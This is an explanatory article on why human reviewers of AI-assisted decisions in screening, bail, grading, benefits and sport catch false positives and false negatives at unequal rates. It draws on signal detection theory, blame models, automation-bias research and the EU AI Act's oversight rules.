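# Unequal human scrutiny of false positives and false negatives in AI-assisted decisions

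## Two kinds of error and the person who checks them

Unequal scrutiny of false positives and false negatives occurs when people who check an AI system's output correct one kind of mistake more often than the other. Hospitals, courts, schools, police forces and benefits agencies use such systems to sort cases, for example by identifying scans that look like cancer or defendants who are likely to miss a court date. The system flags a person or case when it singles them out for action. It makes a false positive when it flags a case it should have left alone, and a false negative when it fails to flag a case that needed action. A reviewer is a person who can accept or change the output before it takes effect, and is supposed to catch both kinds of error. Reviewers often catch more of one than the other, and which one depends on the setting.

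Breast screening provides clear examples of both kinds of error. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, ran two AI models over about 130,000 old mammograms from a Norwegian hospital. They selected scans that both models placed in the riskiest 5%, although the woman had no cancer diagnosis in the next six years. In roughly 70% of the 120 scans they examined, the AI had marked only calcifications, small deposits of calcium that were harmless in these women. In practice, a radiologist would see a high score and a coloured mark over the spot. To correct the false positive, the radiologist has to examine the spot and find enough evidence to judge it harmless and reject the AI's result. The two radiologists in the study knew that none of the women had cancer, yet they called only 35 of 60 scans negative when they had no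 earlier images for comparison, against 56 of 60 when they had them.

A false negative gives the radiologist nothing specific to check. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected 15 cancers that a commercial AI product had scored below 10%, the vendor's threshold for suspicion, although at least one human reader had thought the scan suspicious. The median tumour measured 9 mm. The product, which was also one of the two in the Norwegian study, marks an image only when the score reaches 10%. A radiologist using it on these women would have seen a low score and an unmarked image, and would have had to search every view of the breast unguided to correct the error.

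*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German workflow in which the same radiologist checks for both kinds of error. The software tags the least suspicious scans "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it shows nothing until the radiologist has finished reading. If the radiologist sees no problem, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 99 seconds for scans in the alert group. Much of that gap is reasonable, since most scans tagged normal are easy to read and an alert means looking twice. Still, the workflow prompts a second look at the software's possible false positives but not at its possible false negatives.

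Crossing the system's output with the truth gives four outcomes, two of which leave the reviewer something to correct.

| | The case warrants a flag | The case does not warrant a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags it | True positive | False positive: the reviewer must reject the flag |
| The system does not flag it | False negative: the reviewer must find the case unaided | True negative |

Which output is called "positive" is a choice, and the word does not mean good news. For example, if a tool that advises judges on bail outputs "high risk", then wrongly marking a defendant who would have returned to court is a false positive. If the tool is reworded to output "suitable for release", the same mistake about that defendant becomes a false negative. Two researchers who chose different wordings could therefore report opposite findings about the same judges. From here on, the positive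 output is the flag, which in bail is "high risk".

Some systems produce a score or a recommendation and flag nobody. For these, the clearer terms are harsh error, which treats a person worse than the facts warrant, and lenient error, which treats them better. In a grading experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), teachers saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. That mark was harsh for teachers who saw work deserving 8 and lenient for those who saw work deserving 2.

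In bail decisions, a false positive is harsh on the defendant and a false negative is lenient, but this correspondence does not hold everywhere. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI that flags probable payment errors in the main US food-assistance programme. A missed error there may leave a household with too much money (lenient) or too little (harsh). In face recognition, a false match is lenient at a passport gate, where it lets the wrong person through, but harsh when checking against a police list, where it can get the wrong person detained. The word "lenient" also does not fit a false negative in cancer screening, which leaves a patient's cancer undetected.

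### Catch rate and override rate

The natural measure of scrutiny is the catch rate, the share of the system's errors of one kind that reviewers correct. There is one for each kind:

- catch rate for false positives = false positives the reviewer corrects ÷ all false positives
- catch rate for false negatives = false negatives the reviewer corrects ÷ all false negatives

An override is any decision that differs from the AI output, whether or not the output was wrong. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs the reviewer saw. An agency can compute its override rate from its own logs, but to compute a catch rate it also needs to know which outputs were errors.

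The two can differ widely. Suppose a system processes 200 cases and makes 20 errors, ten false positives and ten false negatives, and a busy reviewer changes 40 of the outputs.

| | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 10 | 15 | 1 |

The reviewer overrides 20% of the outputs but catches only five of the 20 errors. The other 35 overrides change outputs that were right, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 50. Judged by the override rate alone, this would look like vigorous oversight.

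The reviewer caught 40% of the false positives and 10% of the false negatives, but the higher rate doesn't show skill at spotting bad flags. The reviewer rejected half of all flags, and rejecting half at random would remove five of the ten false ones on average, one more than the reviewer caught. Because a high catch rate can come from either good judgment or a habit of rejecting flags, researchers also need to look at what happens to the correct outputs.

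Reviewers do override correct outputs. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist read scans as second reader and could see what an AI first reader had marked. The radiologist missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had correctly flagged the other 13, which the radiologist dismissed. An override count would include those 13 errors along with the cases where the radiologist rightly corrected the AI. The same caution applies in court. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that US judges frequently override recommendations to release a defendant and order detention instead. This shows which way the judges lean, but not that the tool was wrong about those defendants.

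Researchers who study "reliance" on AI have measures of both sorts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists an agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the system's, and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Neither requires knowing the right answer. The paper also lists relative self-reliance, which does. Among cases where the person began with the right answer and the AI advised a wrong one, it is the share in which the person kept the right answer. This measure is similar to the catch rate but narrower, since it leaves out AI errors where the person's initial answer was also wrong.

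The same literature also uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, which newcomers can easily confuse with the two kinds of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A reviewer who accepts either a false positive or a false negative is therefore over-relying. Scrutiny is unequal when reviewers over-rely on one kind of error more than the other, and an overall over-reliance score does not measure that difference.

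### Three checks on any comparison

A study can easily produce a gap between two catch rates, but the gap is hard to interpret. The study has to pass three checks before anyone can attribute the gap to the reviewer's attention.

Decisions differ in whether and when the right answer becomes known. In the grading experiment it was known from the start, because the teachers received a list marking each of five answers as correct or incorrect and could work out the fair mark by adding. In breast screening the answer comes later, from a biopsy or from years of follow-up. In bail it may never come, because if a judge accepts a "high risk" flag and detains the defendant, nobody will find out whether that defendant would have returned to court. Statisticians say that data have selective labels when the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way.

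Even with complete data, people may disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that no standard outside the legal process can settle whether a court decided correctly. They also discuss a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. A provider of hiring software declares that its selections are fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is an error under the provider's rule, but the employer may look at the seven invitations and judge the process fair, and anti-discrimination law need not agree with either of them. The share of unfair outputs that a reviewer catches therefore depends on whose definition of unfairness is used to count them.

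In mammography, the two kinds of error are usually not equally hard to spot. In the study by van Winkel and colleagues, the cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those that human readers missed, so a radiologist checking for the AI's false negatives is looking for small things. The false positives in Norway were mostly visible specks with a mark on them. If radiologists catch more of these, the reason may be that the specks are easier to see, not that radiologists check for them more carefully. Difficulty also varies within one kind of error. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi, 2026) found that people's success at spotting false face matches depended on which algorithm had produced them and how strictly its operators had set it. Goulas and colleagues made the two kinds of error the same size by setting the proposed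 mark exactly three points too high or too low, which is possible only when the experimenter plants the errors.

To tell whether a reviewer relied on the AI, a researcher needs to know what the reviewer would have decided without it. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the AI also overlooked may have trusted the AI, or might have missed it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records the person's initial decision, the AI's advice and the final decision for each case. A person who starts out right but switches after receiving wrong advice has over-relied on the AI. If the initial decision and the advice agree, the researcher can infer nothing about reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes access to the prediction the person made before seeing the AI's.

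There are two common ways to get this baseline. One is to ask for an answer before showing the advice, though committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. The other is to include a comparison group that works without the aid, as in the prescribing experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. The grading study used a variant in which half the teachers saw the same wrong mark attributed to a human colleague instead of an AI. This comparison isolates the effect of the AI label but doesn't show what teachers would have done with no proposed mark.

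The German screening software provides a baseline for only one of the two errors. The radiologist has already judged the scan when an alert appears, so the researchers know what the alert changed. But the "normal" tag is in the worklist from the start, so there is no record of how the same radiologist would have judged the scan without it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person acts wrongly because the system recommended it. A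 false negative that a reviewer lets stand because of automation bias is an omission error, and a false positive is a commission error. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which Laux and Ruschemeier describe as trusting an algorithm's opinion less than a human's. Neither tendency is enough to produce unequal scrutiny, because someone who accepts every output catches no errors of either kind, and someone who distrusts every output questions flags and clearances alike. Scrutiny becomes unequal only when trust depends on what the output is. This may happen in medicine, where *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal.

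### Human review as the standard safeguard

This matters because human review is often the main protection on offer. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, gave the popular version of this assurance in Monash University's *AI blind spot*: "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that a human must keep discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight any of them call for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call human oversight a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard" but list many ways it fails. The EU's data protection supervisor warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding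 a person does not by itself improve outcomes.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stay aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet apply. They have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the postponement is in force.

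Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers may respond by designing systems that push reviewers to overcorrect, which would harm people whose cases the AI had right. The Act does not address whether reviewers catch false positives and false negatives equally well, and in one case it requires extra checks on positives. When a remote biometric system, such as live face recognition, identifies someone, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, except in police, migration and border work where this is disproportionate under the law. Article 14 does not require a similar check when the system fails to identify someone.

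## Why a reviewer might check one kind of error less

The AI Act requires a second check on a biometric match but not on a non-match. This is partly justified because when a system looks for something rare, most of its mistakes are usually among its flags, so a reviewer with limited time finds more of them there. Reviewers may also need more evidence to say "yes" than to say "no", expect more blame for one kind of mistake than the other, or trust only the system's positive results or only its negative ones. All of these explanations can apply to the same reviewer, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies and sometimes predict opposite results.

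### The yield of checking

Suppose a system reviews 1,000 cases, of which 60 warrant a flag. It is 90% sensitive, so it flags 54 of those 60 and misses six. It is also 90% specific, so it correctly passes 846 of the other 940 and wrongly flags 94.

| | Cases | Errors among them | Chance that a check finds an error | Checks needed per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 148 | 94 | 64% | 1.6 |
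| Not flagged | 852 | 6 | 0.7% | 142 |

Suppose the reviewer has time for 148 checks and recognises every error they look at. Checking every flag removes all 94 false positives and leaves six errors. Spending the same time on randomly chosen cleared cases would find about one miss and leave 99 errors. Checking every flag is therefore the better plan, although its catch rate is 100% for false positives and 0% for false negatives, the largest gap possible. If the two errors do equal harm, this plan is hard to fault, which makes it the strongest argument that unequal scrutiny can be rational.

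Most of the imbalance comes from rarity. If p is the share of cases that are real, then:

- share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − specificity) + p × sensitivity]
- share of clearances that are wrong = p(1 − sensitivity) ÷ [p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

If 500 of the 1,000 cases were real, the same system would be wrong in 10% of its flags and 10% of its clearances, and the reviewer would have no reason to check one group more than the other. If only six were real, about 95% of its flags would be wrong, but fewer than one in 1,000 of its clearances would be.

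Designers often widen the gap between how often reviewers find errors in flagged cases and in cleared ones. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, false alarms usually damage people's trust less than misses do, which has led designers to favour systems that flag more readily. Suppose they lower the threshold for flagging until the system is 97% sensitive and 80% specific. It now makes 188 false flags and fewer than two misses. Checking a flag finds an error 76% of the time, while checking a cleared case finds one about once in 400 checks.

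In the original example, checking a flag is about 90 times as likely to find an error as checking a random cleared case. Checking the cleared case would therefore be a better use of the reviewer's time only if a miss did more than 90 times the harm of a false flag. That may well be true for some cancers or some threats to a child, but it seems unlikely for a routine benefits query.

The break-even point of 90 depends on how reviewers check cases. The German radiologists read scans tagged normal about six times as fast as those in the alert group. If this faster reading still found the missed cancers, the break-even point would fall to about 15. A quick look probably finds fewer of them, though, and if it found only a third, the break-even point would be about 44. Many systems also give each case a score, so reviewers don't have to choose cleared cases at random. If three of the six misses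 were among the 50 highest-scoring cleared cases, a check in that group would find an error 6% of the time, and the break-even point would be about 11.

An agency that can hire more reviewers can check cleared cases without taking time from flagged ones, so it only has to decide whether the extra checks are worthwhile. Finding one miss takes 142 random checks, so they are worthwhile if catching a miss is worth more than 142 checks cost. That could be true even when a miss is far too minor to justify a single overworked reviewer taking time from flagged cases.

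Yield explains which cases a reviewer opens. But an experiment can require participants to examine every case and include equal numbers of flags and clearances, with equal numbers of errors in each. A gap in scrutiny there needs another explanation, unless participants have brought a habit from a job in which most flags are wrong.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who examines every case with the same care can still correct more errors of one kind. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on imperfect evidence, explains why. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of a commuter who looks out the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling into the rain is a miss. Someone who hates getting wet will drive even when the sky is only slightly grey, however well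 they can predict rain from the clouds.

The theory has one number for skill and another for readiness to say "yes". In the simplest version, real and unreal cases both produce evidence of varying strength, and the two sets of values form overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the person's cutoff for saying "yes" lies from the midpoint between the peaks. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formulas:

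- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

H is the hit rate, the share of real cases to which the person says "yes", and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of unreal cases to which they say "yes". The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. (The 90% "sensitivity" of the system in the last example was a hit rate, which is a different thing from d′.)

Wixted compares two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. Participant A says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, while participant B says "old" to 98% and 50%. Their memories are about equally good, with a d′ of about 2 for both, even though A gets 84% of answers right and B only 74%. They differ in c, which is 0 for A and −1 for B because B says "old" more readily.

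If these two were reviewers who judged every case themselves and ignored the AI, they would correct a false negative by saying "yes" to a real case and a false positive by saying "no" to an unreal one. If the AI's errors were no harder to judge than other cases, A would correct 84% of each kind, while B would correct 98% of the false negatives but only 50% of the false positives. B reads every case as skilfully as A does, even though B appears to approve the AI's flags without checking them, so unequal correction rates alone are not evidence of unequal attention.

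Where the cutoff ought to be depends on how common real cases are and on what each outcome is worth. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. They express it as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more probable the evidence must be in a real case than in an unreal one before the person should say "yes":

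β = [(1 − P) ÷ P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) ÷ (V_TP − V_FN)]

P is the probability that a case is real, and the four V terms are the values of a true negative, false positive, true positive and false negative. The second bracket compares the stakes in a case that is not real with the stakes in one that is. When 6% of cases are real and the stakes are equal, β is 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 16. If a miss is 16 times as bad as a false alarm, β drops to about 1, and the person should say "yes" as soon as the evidence favors a real case.

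An AI output changes P, so Douer and Meyer calculate a separate threshold, β, for each output. If the stakes are equal, β is 1.7 for the 148 flagged cases in the running example, of which 54 are real and 94 are not. It is 141 for the 852 cleared cases, of which six are real and 846 are not. So a sensible reviewer should want about 80 times as much evidence to say "yes" after a clearance as after a flag.

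We can convert these thresholds into catch rates if we assume that the reviewer has a d′ of 2, reads all 1,000 cases, knows the system's error rates and has evidence independent of the system's evidence.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false flag | False positives corrected | False negatives corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 90% | 7% |
| 16 | 46% | 46% |
| 50 | 25% | 68% |

When the errors are equally bad, even the ideal reviewer in this table, who is neither lazy nor biased, leaves 93% of the misses in place, because the evidence in most of them isn't strong enough to outweigh a clearance that is right 99% of the time. The imbalance reverses when a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. This is well below the figure of 90 from the yield calculation because that figure applies to a reviewer choosing which cases to open, while 16 applies to one who opens them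 all.

Researchers can distinguish a change in the stakes from a gain in skill by comparing the catch rates for false positives and false negatives. A change in the stakes should raise one rate and lower the other, whereas a gain in skill can raise both.

People seem to roughly follow the theory. Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. For each condition, they calculated how much of the uncertainty about a person's choice remained once the system's output was known. This measure is 0 if the output fully determines the person's choices and 1 if the person ignores it. The theoretical values correlated strongly with the measured ones, except that participants who were poor at the task but had a much better system relied on it less than they should have. Because the measure pools flags and clearances, we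 can't tell from it whether these participants trusted only one of them too little or both.

Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to a reviewer's judgments of an AI's output. The "signal" is an error in that output. A hit is an error the reviewer reports, and a false alarm is a correct output the reviewer reports as wrong. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error given some sign of one. The researchers argue that effective oversight depends on reliable error detection, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. They extend the idea to unfair outputs, for which someone must first choose a standard of fairness, as in the hiring example.

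This version is useful because the remedies differ. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Clearer displays and better training might therefore raise sensitivity. A reviewer who sees the problem but hesitates to object needs a different remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, warns that a checker's accuracy can change because it is better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because it is more inclined to flag errors; a single accuracy score can't distinguish these causes.

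A researcher studying unequal scrutiny can calculate d′ and c separately for flags and clearances. The busy reviewer in the earlier example rejected four of the ten wrong flags and 21 of the 40 right ones, which gives a d′ of −0.3 and a c of 0.1. The same reviewer overrode one of the ten wrong clearances and 14 of the 140 right ones, or 10% of each, so d′ is 0 and c is 1.3. The reviewer could not tell good outputs from bad in either group. The two catch rates differ because this person rejects flags far more readily than clearances.

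### Blame for going against the machine

Besides the consequences of the decision itself, a reviewer may worry about their own position. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. Douer and Meyer (2023) recount in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that an inquiry found the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Anyone who handles such warnings could conclude that ignoring one is dangerous.

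McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this worry in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge decides whether to detain or release a defendant and has some information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court. The algorithm bases its recommendation on its own information. The judge and the algorithm's designer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is, but the judge suffers an extra loss when a decision goes against the recommendation and proves wrong.

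Suppose wrongful detention costs 1 and wrongful release costs 3. Let p be the judge's estimate of the risk that the defendant, if released, will miss court or commit a crime. Releasing has an expected cost of 3p, and detaining has an expected cost of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 25%, so the judge releases anyone at or below that risk. Now add a penalty of 4 for a wrongful release after a "detain" output. Releasing then has an expected cost to the judge of 7p, and the threshold falls to one in eight, or 12.5%. If D is the cost of wrongful detention, R the cost of wrongful release and B the penalty for going against the output, the general thresholds are:

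- with no penalty: D ÷ (D + R)
- after a "detain" output: D ÷ (D + R + B)
- after a "release" output: (D + B) ÷ (D + R + B)

B can differ depending on the output. In this example, it is 4 after "detain" and 0 after "release", so the threshold after "release" stays at 25%.

Suppose the algorithm flags 100 defendants for detention and the judge puts their risk at 20%. Eighty of them would cause no trouble if released. Releasing all 100 would mean a loss to society of 60 (20 failures at 3 each), against 80 for detaining them all. But the judge's own loss from releasing them would be 140, so the judge detains them, and 80 false flags go uncorrected. The judge's 20% estimate already includes what the recommendation reveals about risk, so the penalty pushes the judge further toward detention than the information warrants.

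McLaughlin and Spiess give reasons to expect reviewers to be penalized more for one kind of error than for the other. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but a wrongful detention stays hidden because no one observes what the defendant would have done if released (the "selective labels" problem). A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may face questions from an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice claim. A manager rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. In each case the reviewer is safer accepting a flag. A "release" output can have the opposite effect by giving a judge a justification for leniency, as bail recommendations in Kentucky may have done.

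Fear of blame doesn't always lead reviewers to let flags stand, however. Bank staff who review fraud alerts see many false ones, and Douer and Meyer note that the serious consequences of a wrong decision may make staff less willing to follow an alert. Which errors go uncorrected depends on which mistake the reviewer will be blamed for.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, can have the same effect as a penalty from an employer or the press if people treat the recommendation as their reference point. If losses count double, the threshold in the bail example falls to 14% after "detain" and rises to 40% after "release". The judge then follows both recommendations too closely and misses wrongful releases as well as wrongful detentions.

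In the main model the penalty applies only if the judge turns out to be wrong, so a judge who is certain that a flag is false will still reject it, and the false flags that remain are those the judge doubts but isn't sure about. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty for every override, even a correct one, which might represent having to justify each override in writing. A penalty of 0.5 for overriding "detain" lowers the threshold to the same 12.5%. With a penalty above 1, the judge would never override a "detain" output, even when certain it was wrong. An agency that makes overrides laborious could therefore leave even obvious errors uncorrected.

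Under these conditions, a recommendation can make decisions worse than no recommendation. One remedy is to issue the recommendation that distorts decisions less often, which in the bail example means recommending detention in fewer cases. The other is to make no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. If no penalty applies when the algorithm is silent, the judge returns to the 25% threshold and makes full use of what they saw in the courtroom. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a designer who can choose "detain", "release" or silence can always find a rule that does at least as well as the judge alone or the algorithm alone.

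They apply the same idea to numerical risk scores. Hiding scores in a narrow band around the borderline can improve the decisions of a judge who fears blame, because the benefit of judging more freely outweighs the lost information. In the example, many of the defendants at 20% risk might then go free. Hiding scores can't help a judge who has no fear of blame, because it only takes information away.

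The proposal would do little for a person whom the algorithm wrongly flags with high confidence, since that recommendation would still appear and carry the penalty. It also depends on everyone treating a missing recommendation as neutral. If judges and journalists came to read it as "could not be cleared", the blame would return. The result about judges is still theoretical, although McLaughlin and Spiess point to a sepsis algorithm that others trained to answer "I don't know".

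Another possibility is to change how people assign blame. Douer and Meyer propose measuring how reasonable an action was given what the person knew at the time. If the two errors are weighted as above, releasing a defendant at 20% risk is the best available decision, even if that defendant later disappears. A court or hospital that judged overrides this way would remove much of the penalty in the model.

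### Tennis umpires under electronic review

Professional tennis offers a field test of whether the fear of being overruled changes the mix of errors. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructed where the ball had landed, a large screen showed the result to the stadium, and that result replaced the official's call if the two differed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls with and without this review in 698 men's matches, 109 of them played before the review was introduced. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments before then, so the researchers could check calls from both periods, whether or not players had challenged them, with an average error of about 4 mm.

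In tennis, when a player overturned a wrong "in" call during a rally, the point was over and its winner was clear. When a wrong "out" call was overturned, play had already stopped, so the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players could dispute that decision too.

After review began, officials called more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Officials showed no sign of relying on the machine to catch their mistakes. Their overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

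Officials moved towards wrong "in" calls, which were less awkward to put right but more likely to be reversed, so fear of being overruled doesn't quite describe the shift. Players overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls near the line and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. An official who simply wanted fewer reversals therefore had some reason to call more balls out.

Their behaviour during matches fits this reading. After a reversal, officials shifted their later close calls away from the type of mistake just shown on the screen. The shift was about 9 points larger for each wrong "out" call than for each wrong "in" call. Later calls also shifted more after a reversal than after a challenge the official won, so being challenged does not fully explain the shift.

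Almog and colleagues can't rule out other causes. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and nearly all the matches without review were played earlier. The change in errors just outside the line exceeded the change just inside it by 14.5 points. Among tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A leading official of the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. But officials may have learned from the screen that they had been calling too many close balls out, which would produce the same shift even if they didn't fear an argument.

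The order of events also differs from most AI-assisted work, because a line judge calls the ball before the machine gives any answer and so has no output to defer to. The study still supports the premise that people move their threshold when one mistake becomes more troublesome for them than the other. Almog and colleagues cite early research on baseball's 2026 challenge system for balls and strikes that also found umpires adjusting their thresholds under uneven pressure from challenges.

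Whether tennis gained from the shift depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. After review, officials and machine together left 4.1 wrong "in" calls and 4.9 wrong "out" calls per 100 balls near the line. If the two are equally bad and reversals do no harm, the officials' response made the technology more valuable. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, their response made the technology less valuable, even though fewer errors remained.

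### Beliefs about the machine

Unlike the ideal reviewer in the signal detection example, real reviewers have to guess how often the system's flags and clearances are wrong, and they may guess well about one and badly about the other. A reviewer who trusts only one kind of output will defer to the system only on that kind. For example, a teacher who thinks that AI sometimes marks too harshly but never too generously would check a low mark and accept a high one.

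A reviewer who is neither careless nor unconditionally trusting can still correct far fewer errors of one kind because they misjudge the system's accuracy. Suppose we change the running example by making a miss 16 times as bad as a false flag, so that a well-informed reviewer corrects 46% of each. Another reviewer believes that the system catches 99% of real cases, when it actually catches 90%. This hardly changes their view of flags, so they still correct 44% of the false ones. But they think a cleared case is a tenth as likely to be real as it is, so they correct only 11% of the misses. A reviewer who instead overrates the system's specificity by the same amount corrects 44% of the misses and 11% of the false flags.

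Reviewers probably correct mistaken beliefs about flags faster than mistaken beliefs about clearances. In the example, nearly two flags in three are false, and a reviewer who investigates them will notice within a day. Six of the 852 clearances are misses, and reviewers seldom hear about the ones they let through. A reviewer who starts out trusting clearances too much may therefore continue to do so for years.

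People can be slow to notice even a marked change. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI that became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Afterwards only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Their average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0. In the group that judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, confidence in those first judgments also fell, although the judgments were no worse. Some participants may have sensed that something was wrong and partly blamed themselves.

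If beliefs cause the unequal checking, information should reduce it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people take on less of an AI's bias. But a general warning may lower trust in flags and clearances equally, leaving the gap between them. The sharper test is to tell reviewers about one kind of error, for instance that the system misses one real case in ten, and see whether they catch more of those errors without rejecting more of the system's other outputs.

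| Account | Which errors survive | What should change the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of checking | Misses, when real cases are rare | More common real cases, better-targeted checks of clearances, or much costlier misses |
| Criterion | Misses if the reviewer wants strong evidence to say "yes", false flags if weak evidence is enough | New stakes or prevalence, with one catch rate rising as the other falls |
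| Blame | Doubtful false flags, where rejecting a flag is the riskier choice for the reviewer | Protection for reasonable overrides, or silence when the system is unsure |
| Beliefs about the machine | Errors in whichever direction the reviewer trusts the system | Accurate information about errors in that direction |

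## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed signals

Psychologists who study how people work with machines encountered this problem long before current AI systems. Automatic warnings in cockpits and control rooms were sometimes false, and some real faults triggered no warning. From the 1990s onwards, researchers built simulations in which they planted errors in an automated aid and could compare people working with and without it.

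### Compliance and reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on as if all is well while it is silent. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of a fire warning is complying, while a pilot who ignores the engine gauges because no warning has sounded is relying. When people review AI outputs, too much compliance leaves false positives uncorrected, and too much reliance does the same for false negatives.

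On Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. Someone who learns that an alarm is often false has good reason to doubt the alarm but no new reason to doubt the silence. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) describe roughly this pattern in their research review, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*. After many missed events, people monitor the system more, and after many false alarms, they take time to verify each alarm before acting. If people always behaved this way, they would direct their scrutiny at the kind of output that is often wrong.

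Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe how people respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it when designers set thresholds so low that most alarms are false. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. It leads people to catch a larger share of false positives, but also to answer true alarms late or not at all.

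### Wrong instructions and missing ones

In *Automation*, Skitka describes a flight-simulation experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that contradicted the gauges or map on six others.

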